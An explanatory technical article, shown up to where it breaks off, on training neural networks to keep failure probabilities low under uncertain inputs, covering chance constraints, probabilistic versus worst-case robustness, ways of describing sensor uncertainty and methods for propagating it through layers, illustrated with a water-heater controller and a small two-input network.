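# Training neural networks to be safe under uncertain inputs: propagated uncertainty and chance constraints in the loss

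## What it means to train for a low probability of failure

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a camera image or a sensor reading into an output such as a label or a control signal. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct ones. Ordinary training treats each example as exact. In use, sensors drift and images blur, and a network that does well on clean examples may produce an unacceptable output on slightly altered ones. One family of methods estimates during training how likely an unacceptable output is when the input is uncertain, and adds a penalty for that likelihood to the quantity that training minimises.

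### One sensor and one limit

Suppose a network controls the electric heater in a water tank. It takes a temperature reading from a sensor and sets the heater's power, which must not exceed 10 kilowatts. Given the exact current temperature, the network would correctly output 8 kilowatts. But the sensor is often off by a degree or so, and each degree it reads too low adds 1 kilowatt to the output.

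The sensor error is a *perturbation*, a change to the input that should not change the correct output. If $x$ is the true temperature, $\delta$ is the error and $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, then the output is $f_\theta(x+\delta)$. The *safe set* $S$ contains the acceptable outputs, which here are those up to 10 kilowatts. For a classifier, a network that assigns labels, the safe set contains the outputs in which the correct label has the highest score.

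Any talk of probability needs a *perturbation distribution* $r$, the distribution from which the errors are assumed to come. Let it be a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and a standard deviation of one degree. The mean is the long-run average. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The heater's power then also follows a Gaussian, with a mean of 8 kilowatts and a standard deviation of 1. The *failure probability* is the probability that the output falls outside the safe set:

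$$p(x)=\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)\notin S\big].$$

The limit lies two standard deviations above the mean, so $p(x)$ is about 2.3 percent. In the long run, about 23 of every 1,000 sensor errors would push the heater past its limit.

Work on classifiers usually reports the complement of the failure probability, called *probabilistic robustness* (PR), which is the probability that a prediction stays correct under random perturbations. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines PR by whether the prediction stays the same, whereas *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it by whether the prediction matches the true label. If a network consistently gives the same wrong label for an input, PR is high under the first definition and low under the second.

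The *tolerance* $\rho$ is the largest failure probability that the designer will accept, and the requirement $p(x)\le\rho$ is a *chance constraint*. The heater meets it at a tolerance of 5 percent but not at 1 percent. The value of $\rho$ has to come from outside the mathematics. Zhao points to safety standards such as IEC 61508, which tie acceptable risk to how critical a system is, but warns that safety is a property of whole systems. A thermal cut-out on the tank might make a fairly unreliable network tolerable, and how to convert a failure probability for the network into one for the system is still an open research problem.

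A chance constraint is also a limit on a quantile. The 95 percent quantile of the output is the value that 95 percent of outputs do not exceed, about 9.6 kilowatts here, and the 99 percent quantile is about 10.3. Requiring a failure probability of at most 5 percent is the same as requiring the 95 percent quantile to be at most 10, an equivalence that Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, state under the quantile's financial name, value at risk. For a Gaussian output with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ it becomes

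$$\mu+\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)\,\sigma\le 10,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)$ is a number of standard deviations: 1.64 for a tolerance of 5 percent, 2.33 for 1 percent. So there are two ways to make the heater safer. Training can lower the average power, or it can make the output less sensitive to the sensor.

With several uncertain inputs, the failure probability also depends on their covariances. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when they tend to err in the same direction. For example, the tank might have a second sensor, with each sensor's error contributing a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt to the power. If the errors are unrelated, their variances add up to 2 and the failure probability is about 8 percent. If the sensors share a faulty power supply and always err together, the variance is 4 and the failure probability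 is about 16 percent, even though each sensor is individually just as accurate.

### Three goals for training

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of using the loss when inputs are uncertain. In its formulas, adapted here to a general safe set, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $(x,y)$ is an example with its correct output, and $\ell$ is the loss.

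A designer can ask for a low average loss over examples and perturbations:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

Or the designer can ask for a failure probability of at most $\rho$, and minimise the share of examples on which the network breaks that chance constraint:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)\notin S\big]>\rho\ \Big].$$

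The strictest demand is that no perturbation in an *uncertainty set* $\Delta$ cause a failure. This is *worst-case robustness*, and the matching training problem minimises the largest loss that any perturbation in the set can produce:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The formula for the share of examples that break the chance constraint contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse, one over perturbations of a single input and one over inputs. A classifier with an overall failure probability of 1 percent might fail on 1 percent of the perturbations of every image, or it might fail on every perturbation of 1 percent of the images and never on the others. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the classifier meets the chance constraint on every image in the first case but breaks it on 1 percent of the images in the second.

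Two models can rank differently under the three goals. In the table below, ten sensor errors are equally likely, the right power is always 8 kilowatts, and the loss is the distance between the output and 8. Outputs above 10 are failures.

| Sensor error | Model A, output in kW | Model B, output in kW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
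| 6 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| 9 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 13.0 |
| **Average loss** | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| **Failure probability** | 30% | 10% |
| **Largest loss** | 2.4 | 5.0 |

Model A has the lower average loss and the lower largest loss, but only model B meets the chance constraint with a tolerance of 10 percent. A strict ban on failure anywhere in the set would rule out both models. The failure probability counts overshoots regardless of size, so model B's jump to 13 kilowatts counts the same as a jump to 10.1 would. This is appropriate if a fuse blows at 10 kilowatts. If the damage grows with the excess, three small overshoots may well do less harm than one large one, and a measure such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst stated fraction of cases, fits better.

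Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that most applications have some acceptable level of risk. They take the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train such a network to perfection, and it will probably be too large for anyone to prove it perfect. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it, and for that decision, knowing the probability that it will fail is much more useful than knowing that a counterexample exists.

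A stricter safety requirement also makes the heater's controller less responsive. If the mean output stays at 8 kilowatts, a tolerance of 5 percent allows the output to change by about 1.2 kilowatts per degree of sensor error, and a tolerance of 1 percent allows 0.86. For the worst-case goal, the designer must first decide where the set of errors ends, because a Gaussian gives some probability to errors of any size. If the set ends at three degrees either way, the limit is 0.67 kilowatts per degree. A controller that reacts less to sensor errors also reacts less when the water really cools. Robey and colleagues likewise criticize worst-case training of classifiers for giving up accuracy on ordinary inputs to guard against a few rare perturbations.

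The argument fails when an attacker chooses the perturbations, because the attacker does not draw from $r$ and will look for the rare inputs on which a small tolerance permits failure. Zhao therefore assigns worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to benign settings, where disturbances come from weather, wear and noise. That division seems right, but even in a benign setting the failure probability is only as accurate as the assumed distribution.

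### Gradients, noise and adversaries

Almost all neural networks learn by gradient-based training. The gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. The training program computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. This method is usually called stochastic gradient descent.

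*Noise training* changes only the training examples. Before each step, the program adds random perturbations drawn from $r$ to the inputs and leaves the correct outputs unchanged. Over many steps, this minimises the loss averaged across perturbations.

*Adversarial training* searches for inputs that raise the loss instead of drawing them at random. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes it as two nested problems. To solve the inner one, the search starts from a point in the uncertainty set and repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss, pulling it back whenever it leaves the set. To solve the outer one, training takes an ordinary step on the input that the search found. For the heater, the search would soon settle on the sensor reading three degrees low, and training would concentrate on that case.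 The search may miss the worst perturbation, so low loss on the inputs it finds suggests worst-case robustness but doesn't prove it.

Neither method works on the failure probability directly. Doing so is hard because a failure count changes in jumps. If a small change in the weights lowers model A's tenth output from 10.4 to 10.3 kilowatts, the count stays at three, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show that the change was an improvement. Computing the probability exactly is also usually infeasible. Every method for this goal therefore needs a substitute. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, train on a lower bound on PR that they can estimate.

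### Where the idea comes from

Chance constraints began with *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958), which studied how to schedule heating oil production when weather and demand were uncertain and supplies had to stay above a minimum. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) introduced the name. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) described conditions under which a planner can convert such a problem into one with no random elements. The Gaussian formula for the heater is a conversion of this kind.

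Such conversions are rare. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, review six decades of work and find that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A single linear constraint with Gaussian uncertainty may be the only easy case. The general alternative is to sample many scenarios and require the constraint to hold in all of them. But Nemirovski and Shapiro calculate that a standard guarantee requires 285,063 scenarios for 200 decision variables and a tolerance of 1 percent. The guarantee also assumes a convex problem, roughly one where any local optimum is the best solution overall, and training a neural network is not convex.

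Noise came into neural-network training for a different purpose. In the early 1990s Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, used it to help networks trained on small samples do better on new data. Their procedure for classifiers picks a training example at random, adds scaled noise to its input and keeps its label. It helped in their simulations, but they cautioned against choosing the amount of noise blindly. *Training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization*, a later paper in *Neural Computation*, built on an earlier finding that adding noise amounts to adding a term to the error function. Minimising that term directly can go wrong because it has no lower bound, but the paper showed that for training purposes it reduces to a better-behaved form. A program can therefore sometimes calculate the effect of noise instead of sampling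 it, which is also the idea behind propagating uncertainty through a network.

Webb and colleagues introduced the probabilistic measure of network robustness in 2018. Computing it requires a network, a distribution over inputs and a function whose value is at least zero when the network violates some property. In one of their examples, a network chooses among five steering instructions for an unmanned aircraft, and violations correspond to collisions. Such failures can be so rare that plain sampling finds none, so they adapted a method that splits a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. For example, if a tenth of the samples pass each of six stages, the estimated probability is one in a million.

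All this work concerned networks that were already trained. Training networks to do well on the measure came later and remains a small field. In late 2025, *PRBench* counted only four studies that tried this for classifiers.

### The procedure

The methods differ a good deal in detail, but most follow the same steps.

1. Describe the uncertainty. For the heater this means choosing the Gaussian and its standard deviation, ideally from records of how the sensor errs.
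2. Propagate it. Work out what the input uncertainty does to the output, either by calculating the output's mean and variance layer by layer or by running many perturbed inputs through the network.
3. Penalise the risk. Turn the result into an estimate or bound of the failure probability, or a smoother stand-in for it, and add this to the ordinary loss.
4. Train by gradient descent on the combined loss.
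5. Test the network on fresh perturbations, including kinds that training left out.

A network that met its failure tolerance under the training distribution can exceed it if the input distribution changes. Suppose the sensor ages and starts to read half a degree low on average, with the same spread as before. The heater's mean power rises to 8.5 kilowatts, and its failure probability rises from 2.3 to 6.7 percent, above the 5 percent tolerance.

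## Choosing which uncertainty to train against

The ageing sensor pushed the heater past its tolerance because the network had been trained for a single, fixed distribution of errors. If the designer assumes less about the errors, the network stays safe under more kinds of error but has to react less to its inputs, so it matters how much is really uncertain and why.

### Noise and ignorance

*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, distinguishes variability, which comes from real fluctuations, from ignorance, which comes from missing knowledge. Risk analysts call them aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. More data can reduce ignorance but not variability.

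The heater's sensor readings scatter from moment to moment, and they may also have a constant bias that nobody has measured. To estimate the scatter, an engineer can hold the water at a steady temperature and take repeated readings. With 100 readings and Gaussian errors, the estimated standard deviation will typically be off by about 7 percent. Repeated readings won't reveal the bias, however many the engineer takes, so finding it requires comparing the sensor with a more accurate thermometer.

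Treating a fixed but unknown error as random noise can hide a failure. Suppose half of a factory's heaters have sensors that read 0.5 degrees low, and the rest have sensors that read 0.5 degrees high. The average failure probability across all the heaters is about 3.7 percent, which meets a tolerance of 5 percent. But the heaters whose sensors read low fail 6.7 percent of the time for as long as they are in use.

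Designers may also be ignorant about the world the network acts in, such as how fast the tank cools. A common way to estimate this is an ensemble: several networks that learn the same task from different starting weights or different samples of the data. If each of $M$ networks predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, the total variance is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2,$$

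where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The first sum estimates noise and the second estimates ignorance. If five networks predict water temperatures of 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 degrees, each with a noise variance of 1, the disagreement adds 2 and the total is 3. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks that share data and a design can all be wrong in the same way.

### Four descriptions of the same sensor

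The simplest description is a bounded set, which needs only the largest possible error, perhaps from the sensor's data sheet. It requires no assumption about how likely each error is or how errors in different inputs are related. However, it gives no failure probability, and training has to treat a rare error at the edge of the set as seriously as a common one.

A known distribution gives an exact failure probability and is easy to sample from. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) also point out, in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, that random errors need not have an upper limit. But the designer has to know the shape of the distribution, including its tails, and small samples rarely show the tails. An error that occurs 1 percent of the time is absent from 37 percent of samples of 100 readings. Ferson and colleagues think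 a Gaussian model of measurement error is reasonable when errors are small and independent and the analyst only wants a best estimate. They think it is too inflexible for studying tail risks, where errors are often large, biased and correlated.

An *ambiguity set* is an uncertainty set made up of distributions. The usual version contains every distribution with a given mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

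$$\mathcal{P}(\mu,\Sigma)=\{\,r:\ \mathbb{E}_r[\delta]=\mu,\ \operatorname{Cov}_r[\delta]=\Sigma\,\}.$$

Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, favours this set because the mean and covariance are often available from data, and nobody has to assume a Gaussian. However, using the set makes training more conservative. For the heater, the worst distribution in the set has the same mean of 8 kilowatts and standard deviation of 1 as the Gaussian, but it puts the output just above the 10-kilowatt limit almost 20 percent of the time and near 7.5 otherwise. The Gaussian exceeds the limit 2.3 percent of the time. At a tolerance of 5 percent, a training loss built on this set has to keep the mean output 4.4 standard deviations below the limit, compared with 1.6 for a Gaussian.

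A *probability box*, or p-box, puts limits on the distribution function, which gives the probability that the error is at most $t$:

$$\underline{F}(t)\le\mathbb{P}(\delta\le t)\le\overline{F}(t)\quad\text{for every } t.$$

A p-box allows any distribution that stays between its two curves. A designer might know, for example, that the sensor's bias is at most half a degree either way and that its standard deviation is between 0.8 and 1.2 degrees. The curves that enclose all Gaussians in those ranges put the heater's failure probability between 0.1 and 10.6 percent. With the aged sensor, the probability is 6.7 percent, which is within these bounds. Ferson and colleagues say that p-boxes can handle distributions that change over time.

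| Description | What the designer knows about the error | Result for the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded set | It is never more than 3 degrees | Output can reach 11 kW, so the heater is unsafe |
| Known distribution | It is Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Failure probability of 2.3% |
| Ambiguity set | It has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Failure probability of up to 20% |
| Probability box | Its distribution function lies between two curves | Failure probability of 0.1% to 10.6% |

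A p-box can also be built directly from measurements. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method draws a band of constant height around the observed distribution function. With 100 readings, a 95 percent confidence band extends about 13 percentage points above and below that function, which is too wide to be useful for a tolerance of 1 percent. Narrowing it to one point on each side takes more than 18,000 readings. If the designer only cares about errors above one fixed size, about 300 readings with no such error are enough to show, with the same confidence, that their probability is below 1 percent. But the error size that causes a failure changes with the weights during training, so the designer needs limits on the whole distribution.

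Ferson and colleagues warn that, beyond the range of the data, the limits of such bands depend on the largest value the analyst considers possible. In their example with 15 measurements, the upper limit on the mean rose linearly with that value. They also warn that calculations with p-boxes guarantee a correct answer only if the true distribution is certain to lie inside the p-box, which a 95 percent band doesn't ensure.

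For neural networks, p-boxes are still mainly a tool for checking finished models. Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, applied them to ACAS Xu, a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Separate p-boxes for each input don't specify how the inputs vary together. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, also bound that dependence, but they have not yet implemented their method. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, so it is far from feasible for an image classifier with thousands of inputs.

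### Why random and worst-case errors drift apart

The choice between a bounded set and a distribution makes a moderate difference with one sensor and a very large one with thousands of inputs, as a linear score shows.

Let the score be $\sum_i w_i x_i$ with $n$ inputs, where every weight has the same size $a$ and may be positive or negative. Each input can change by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction, so the perturbations form a box. At the worst point of the box, every input moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score, so the score falls by $na\varepsilon$.

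Now draw each change independently and uniformly from the same range. A uniform variable between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has variance $\varepsilon^2/3$, so each input contributes $a^2\varepsilon^2/3$ to the variance of the score. The total is $na^2\varepsilon^2/3$. Dividing the worst fall by the standard deviation gives

$$\frac{na\varepsilon}{a\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}}=\sqrt{3n}.$$

The worst-case change in the score grows with the number of inputs $n$, but the typical random change grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, because random changes to the inputs mostly cancel. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the worst point of the box moves the score by $\sqrt{3\times3072}=96$ times the standard deviation that uniform noise causes. The ratio is 1.7 for a single sensor and 672 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

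If a linear classifier's score is five standard deviations above the point where the label changes, uniform noise changes the label in about three of every ten million draws. An attacker can change it every time with about 5 percent of the permitted change in each pixel. The ratio of the attacker's largest possible change in the score to the score's standard deviation under noise is smaller if a few weights dominate, and it falls to 1.7 if only one pixel has a nonzero weight. Real networks aren't linear, but measurements on them show a similar gap between noise and attacks.

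### A conservative estimate when the distribution is unknown

Between uniform noise and the worst point lie a great many other distributions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, look for the one that does the most harm. They define non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR) as the lowest PR that any distribution in a permitted family $\mathcal{R}$ produces:

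$$\mathrm{NPPR}(x)=\inf_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)\in S\big].$$

NPPR is at least worst-case robustness and at most the PR under each distribution in the family. If the family includes distributions that put all their probability on a single perturbation, NPPR equals worst-case robustness. NPPR therefore depends on which distributions the assessor leaves out of the family.

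Wang and colleagues draw perturbations from a mixture of a few Gaussians. They freeze the classifier and train a small second network to choose the mixture's weights, means and covariances. Because a full covariance matrix over all pixels would be too large, they draw the perturbations in a smaller space, enlarge them to image size by smooth interpolation and squash them to fit inside the box. Gradient descent adjusts the mixture to reduce the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label. They then draw new perturbations for test images and count how often the classifier is still right.

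The table gives their results for ResNet18, a common image classifier, on three standard collections of small images. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and each could change by up to 16. The percentages cover only images that the network classified correctly without noise. The gradient search is a three-step version of the one used in adversarial training.

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
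|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.21% | 91.48% | 95.17% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.28% | 86.51% | 92.26% |
| Learned distribution (NPPR) | 76.29% | 58.65% | 53.20% |
| Gradient search | 3.10% | 2.45% | 0.45% |

On CIFAR-10, the estimated failure probability rises from about 3 percent under uniform noise to about 24 percent under the learned distribution. If the real noise resembled the learned distribution, a designer who assumed uniform noise would underestimate the failure probability by a factor of about eight.

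The true minimum is probably much lower than 76 percent. A mixture that can adapt to each image should be able to lower the estimate at least as much as one that can't. But with seven Gaussians, the estimate was 84.17 percent when the mixture depended on the image and 73.25 percent when it didn't, so the search must have stopped short of the minimum. When Wang and colleagues let the mixture depend on the label and dropped the interpolation step, the estimate fell to 36.92 percent. They left that version out of their main experiments because it was unstable and required too much computation for large images. Longer searches also lowered the estimate. On a small set of CIFAR-10 images, the estimate with a single Gaussian fell from 50 percent after 100 passes through the data to 34 percent after 500, and the main results used only 50 passes. The published values are therefore better read as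 upper estimates of NPPR than as lower bounds on the classifier's reliability.

NPPR assesses a classifier that has already been trained. Fitting the mixture for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 took about an hour on one graphics card, and using NPPR during training would require refitting the mixture repeatedly as the weights changed.

### How a wrong choice shows

If the uncertainty set is too small, a network that does well inside it still fails on ordinary disturbances outside it. Wang and colleagues also tested ResNet18 on mild motion blur, which can change pixels near an edge by far more than 16 levels. On Tiny ImageNet, the network kept only 33.78 percent of its normal accuracy, well below the supposedly conservative 53.20 percent. Results also depend heavily on the size of the box. On CIFAR-10, the same learned mixture gave 96.75 percent when pixels could change by 4 levels and 52.49 percent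 when they could change by 32.

Tails that are too thin are harder to notice, because the mean and covariance can still be correct. Kishida tested a small classifier of handwritten digits on random inputs from six distributions, all with the mean and covariance of images of the digit 6. The classifier was right on every input from the Gaussian, but on only 94.3 percent of those from Student's t-distribution, which produces extreme values more often. In the worst fifth of cases, the score for 6 was on average 4.28 above the highest other score under the Gaussian, but 0.09 below it under Student's t. The test covered only one digit, but it shows that distributions with the same mean and covariance can have different failure probabilities.

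Missing correlations tend to show up as clustered failures. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, call it a pernicious myth that analysts can ignore dependence. In their example, two events have probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. The probability that both occur is 0.064 if they are independent, but 0.22 if the rarer event never happens without the other. They note that shared causes such as fire, flooding or vibration often account for more engineering failures than random faults in separate parts.

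When a lighting error shifts every pixel of an image by the same random amount, the effect on the linear score depends on the signs of the weights. If all 3,072 weights are positive, the standard deviation of the score is 55 times what independent noise of the same size would cause. If half the weights are negative, the shared error cancels out. Independent pixel noise is therefore a poor substitute for fog or a change in lighting, because it can lead to either too low or too high an estimate of the score's uncertainty.

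A radius can also be so large that the correct answer changes, and the altered inputs then no longer count as perturbations. If training allows sensor errors of 20 degrees, a reading of 50 could come from water at 30 degrees, which needs heating, or at 70, which may not. For images, the upper limit is half the pixel range, because at that radius every image can turn into the same flat grey, and no classifier can give that grey image all the correct labels at once. The same conflict arises at a smaller radius if the boxes around two images with different labels overlap.

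The usual symptom of too large a radius is poor accuracy on clean inputs. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, adversarial training lowered ResNet18's clean accuracy from 87.72 to 72.42 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 56.99 to 21.34 percent on Tiny ImageNet. Such a drop doesn't prove that the radius is too large, since worst-case training often lowers accuracy even when every input in the set keeps its correct label. A more direct check is to have people label examples from the edge of the set.

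## Carrying the uncertainty through the network

Once the designer has described the errors in the inputs, the training program must calculate how they affect the output. This was easy for the heater, because the power rose by a fixed 1 kilowatt for each degree of error. In most networks, some errors change the output more than others, and the size of the change also depends on the input.

A typical network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, $Wx+b$, where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ hold the weights, and then applies an activation function to each sum. The most common activation function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

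If a layer's inputs have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, their weighted sums have mean $W\mu+b$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$, where $W$ is the weight matrix and $b$ is the bias. If the inputs are Gaussian, so are the sums, but ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so its outputs are no longer Gaussian. Kuang and Lin (2026) note in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* that finding the exact output distribution of a deep network is NP-hard. Practical methods therefore sample the output, approximate its distribution or put bounds on it.

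### A network with two inputs

A very small network is enough to compare the methods:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

The inputs are independent Gaussians with means of 1 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. An output above 4 is a failure.

This network is simple enough to solve exactly. When $x_1$ is larger than the absolute value of $x_2$, both ReLUs pass on their inputs, $x_2$ cancels out, and the output is $2x_1$. This case occurs about 75 percent of the time and accounts for nearly all outputs above 4. So the network fails almost exactly when $x_1$ exceeds 2, which is two standard deviations above its mean, and the failure probability is 2.3 percent.

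The rest of the time, at least one ReLU outputs zero where the plain sum would have been negative. This raises the lowest outputs, so the mean is 2.10 instead of 2.00 and the standard deviation is 0.90 instead of 1.00.

### Sampling

The most direct method is to draw $N$ inputs from the perturbation distribution, run the network on each and look at the outputs. It works for any network and any distribution, and its error is easy to estimate. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is

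$$\frac{\sigma_y}{\sqrt N}\ \text{ for the mean}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}\ \text{ for a failure probability } p.$$

With 1,000 samples, the standard errors in the example are 0.03 for the mean and 0.5 percentage points for the failure probability, so a typical run would give a failure probability estimate between 1.8 and 2.8 percent.

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples. Thompson and McCrory (2026) checked this in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* by comparing sampled estimates with exact formulas for a small network that estimates the health of lithium-ion cells from two electrical measurements. When they went from a thousand samples to a million, the error in the mean fell by a factor of 32, almost exactly the square root of the thousandfold increase.

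The rarer a failure is, the more samples it takes to estimate its probability. Estimating a probability of 2.3 percent to within a tenth of its value takes about 4,300 samples, and a probability of one in a million takes about 100 million. During training, the program would have to repeat this for every example at every step. The main reason to calculate the uncertainty instead is to avoid this much sampling.

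### Moment matching

Moment matching keeps only a mean and a covariance matrix at each layer and treats the distribution there as Gaussian. For a Gaussian sum $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the formulas for a ReLU are

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)]=\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)^2]=(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\mu\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

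Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The variance is the second quantity minus the square of the first.

In the example, $x_1+x_2$ has mean 1.5 and variance 0.5, and after the ReLU it has mean 1.504 and variance 0.485. The other sum, $x_1-x_2$, has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5, and after the ReLU it has mean 0.600 and variance 0.320. The two sums are independent because the inputs are Gaussians with equal variances, so the program can add the means and variances after the ReLUs. This gives the exact output mean and standard deviation, which round to 2.10 and 0.90.

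The failure probability is still wrong. A Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation exceeds 4 only 1.7 percent of the time, compared with the true 2.3 percent. The real output can't go below zero and has a longer tail on the high side, which a symmetrical Gaussian doesn't capture.

Usually the sums in a layer are correlated, and the next layer needs their covariances after the ReLU. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024) derived these in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*. Let two sums $z_i$ and $z_j$ have covariance $c_{ij}$. Let $m_i$ be the mean of $z_i$ after the activation function, and $m_i^{(k)}$ the $k$th derivative of $m_i$ with respect to the mean before it. Then the covariance of the two outputs is

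$$c_{ij}\,m_i^{(1)}m_j^{(1)}+\frac{c_{ij}^2}{2!}\,m_i^{(2)}m_j^{(2)}+\frac{c_{ij}^3}{3!}\,m_i^{(3)}m_j^{(3)}+\dots$$

For ReLU, the first term is the old covariance multiplied by the probability that the first sum is positive and the probability that the second is. If each ReLU is active half the time, about a quarter of the covariance remains, and the later terms correct this estimate.

In a network with one hidden layer, like the example, the mean and variance are exact. In deeper networks, the sums entering the second layer are no longer Gaussian. Wright and colleagues loosely justify treating them as Gaussian on the grounds that a sum of many terms tends towards a Gaussian. Kuang and Lin built a small network for which this approximation fails. Its hidden neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next neuron switches on only when that output exceeds 3, so it never does. Moment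 matching replaces the hidden value with a Gaussian of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which exceeds 3 about 2.3 percent of the time.

### Linearised propagation

Linearised propagation treats the whole network as a straight-line function near the mean input. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. The method takes the network's ordinary output at the mean input as the output mean, and estimates the output covariance as

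$$\Sigma_y=J\,\Sigma\,J^\top.$$

In the example, both ReLUs are active at the mean input. The output rises by 2 for each unit increase in $x_1$ and doesn't change with $x_2$, so $J=(2,\ 0)$ and the variance is $4\times0.25=1$. The estimated mean is 2.0 and the estimated standard deviation is 1.0. Both estimates are slightly wrong because the method ignores the inputs for which a ReLU switches off.

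Yet the estimated failure probability of 2.3 percent is correct. The network equals the straight-line function $2x_1$ for nearly all inputs that cause a failure, so the approximation is exact for those inputs. This is luck, because if outputs below 0.5 were the failures instead, the true probability would be 2.9 percent, while linearisation would give 6.7 percent and moment matching 3.7 percent.

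*Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (Petersen, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general argument for linearising. It proves that, for a single ReLU with a Gaussian input, no other Gaussian overlaps more with the true output distribution than the one linearising produces. The second ReLU in the example shows why. Its true output is exactly zero 24 percent of the time and otherwise follows the original bell curve. Linearising keeps that bell curve, so it is right everywhere above zero. Moment matching shifts and narrows the curve to get the mean and variance right, which worsens the fit above zero.

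Linearisation works poorly for a neuron whose sum has a mean just below zero. With a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, the sum is positive 44 percent of the time, but the linearised output is zero with no uncertainty. Linearisation can also be inaccurate for curved activation functions. Kuang and Lin give the example of a network that outputs the sine of its input. The linearised variance grows without limit as the input gets noisier, while the true variance never exceeds one half.

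### Bounds over a set

If the designer describes the errors with a bounded set, the program needs the largest possible output instead of a distribution. Suppose the set is a box that extends two standard deviations in each direction, so $x_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $x_2$ between −0.5 and 1.5. The true maximum output over this box is 4, where $x_1=2$.

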